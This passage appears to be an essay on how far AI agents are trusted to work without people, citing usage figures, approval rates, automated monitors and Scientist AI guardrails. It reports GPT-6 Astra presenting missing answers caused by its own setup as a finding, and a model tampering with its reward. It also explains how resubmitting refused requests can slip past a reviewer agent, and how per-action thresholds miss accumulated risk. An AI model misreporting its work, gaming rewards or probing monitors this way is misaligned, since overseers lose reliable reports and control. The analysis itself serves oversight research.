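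Usage among the developers' own staff is more informative, because they can stop using a tool that wastes their time. According to OpenAI's September report, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of coding-agent output a day at list prices in mid-August 2026. By October the figure was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some researchers reached $23,000 a day. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

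None of this is revenue, since the researchers don't pay the list price. An agent that runs all night may also produce nothing useful. In a hypothetical trade that OpenAI put to 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

Faster research is another reason to expect demand for agents. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the change. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, a developer that believed even the lower figure of 1.5 would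 be reluctant to give up its agents.

### Where agents still need people

OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may also have got better at choosing what to delegate, and the company says its mix of tasks changed, so the whole gain can't be credited to better models.

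Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI also found that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks between January and July. Researchers still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a very small share of what the agents wrote.

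Epoch AI, a research group, tested agents on tasks from its own work and judged them by the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met that standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

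In the October round, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standard on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that every such result would go back for revision if an employee had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean that an agent can take over 65% of the job. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

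An error like this justifies checking the summary, because a reader who trusted it would draw a false conclusion. People also stop checking soon after the errors go away. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

### Evidence that people are leaving the loop

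An agent can sell well while a person still approves each of its actions. To find out whether people are supervising agents less, we need to know how they respond when an agent requests permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default requires a person to approve every action.

New users auto-approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. Part of the increase may come from people changing a default setting they never liked. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, according to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises the study. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and intervening when something looked wrong.

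The median stretch of independent work lasted 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, rising smoothly without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that people give models less freedom than the models could handle, which suggests that autonomy could keep rising for some time even if models stopped improving.

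Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approved 93% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that users approve requests without looking, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 93% if that share of the requests were harmless. A better test would be to slip in some harmful requests and count how many of them users reject.

Inside Anthropic, software already does most of the checking. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports company figures showing that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. No measured work was fully autonomous. Claude also produced some of the ratings behind the 26% figure.

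One automatic monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another reviewed finished work and flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to a person. People at Anthropic supervise the work by setting tasks and receiving results, but they read very little of what the agents do along the way.

Osmani describes a similar change in OpenAI's Codex, where a separate reviewer agent can take over final approval of actions at the edge of what the user has allowed. This is a sensible response to people who click "approve" without reading, but it also makes the approval the output of another scorer. If the working agent can revise and resubmit refused requests, it will eventually find some that the reviewer wrongly accepts, so developers should limit resubmissions as they would any other retries.

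The figures support Gwern on the direction of change and show that it has gone furthest where mistakes are easy to reverse. Most come from programming at AI companies, where staff know the models well and can easily undo a bad edit. Hospitals and courts must weigh much larger losses in the same calculation.

### How search moves into the model

A buyer may also get the effects of a wrapper without using one, because a company can train a model on the outputs the wrapper selected. Meta and Google DeepMind did this with best-of-n, as described earlier. The commercial reason is that it can require far fewer outputs. To serve a million requests with best-of-100, a company must generate 100 million outputs. It could instead run best-of-100 on 100,000 training prompts, which takes 10 million outputs, and train the model on the winners. Serving each request with a single draw then takes another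 million outputs, for a total of 11 million plus the cost of training.

Repeating the process makes the selection much stronger. The best of 100 draws has a percentile below u with probability u¹⁰⁰. If training reproduces that distribution exactly, and the company runs best-of-100 again on the new model, the probability becomes (u¹⁰⁰)¹⁰⁰, or u¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Two rounds of best-of-100 are therefore equivalent to best-of-10,000 on the original model. The original model writes the delivery plan that leaves out three customers once in 10,000 draws, and the simulator always ranks that plan first. The rates for this plan are as follows.

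| Model | Loophole in a single draw | Loophole with best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01% | 1% |
| After one round of training on winners | 1% | 63% |
| After two rounds | 63% | almost 100% |

In practice, training copies its examples imperfectly, and a developer could remove bad plans from the training data. But each round of training raises the starting rate to which the n-fold limit applies.

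After the first round, the loophole is easier to find, because someone who read 1,000 single plans would now see about ten examples of it. But the company can no longer turn the search off. It also has no rejected candidates to compare with the winner, and an inspector who finds no search in the scaffold might mistake the model for a plain predictor.

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, was designed to use this cycle. Its network learned to predict the moves that its tree search had selected, and the improved network then made the next search stronger. Language models can learn the behaviour of an agent loop in the same way if their training data include records of successful agents, as K2-Horizon's did. This training can also teach a model to cheat. McKee-Reid and colleagues saw a model tamper with its reward only after they had trained it on successful outputs from its own loops.

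### A predictor designed to stay one

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Both parts would estimate their own uncertainty. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

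Such a system could help researchers without trying to please them, which removes one source of persuasive but wrong answers. It is also meant to estimate whether statements are true, rather than to imitate human text.

Anyone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent with a short program that lists possible actions, uses the Scientist AI to estimate how likely each one is to achieve some goal, and carries out the action with the highest probability. This is Karnofsky's two-step agent with an unusually good first step. Unbiased probabilities would make the agent less prone to overrate its plans, but they would not correct a badly chosen goal. The wholesaler's program, for example, would still drop the three customers even with an excellent forecast of fuel costs.

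Bengio and colleagues allow for the possibility that others will build agents despite the risks, and one of the main uses they propose for their Scientist AI is as a guardrail for those agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the software would block the action if the estimate was above a threshold. They address their case to policymakers as well as developers, so the plan doesn't depend on the design alone.

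The threshold would have to cover whole tasks as well as single steps. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of serious harm, and the threshold is just above 0.1%, every action passes and the chance of at least one serious harm is 63%. The guardrail could add up the estimates and stop the agent once their total reached a fixed limit, but this would end many long tasks early.

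A guardrail also protects people only from agents whose operators install it. Someone with a private copy of the Scientist AI could run it in an agent loop without the guardrail, so the developers would need to control who can query the model and watch for patterns of questions that suggest a planner is using it.
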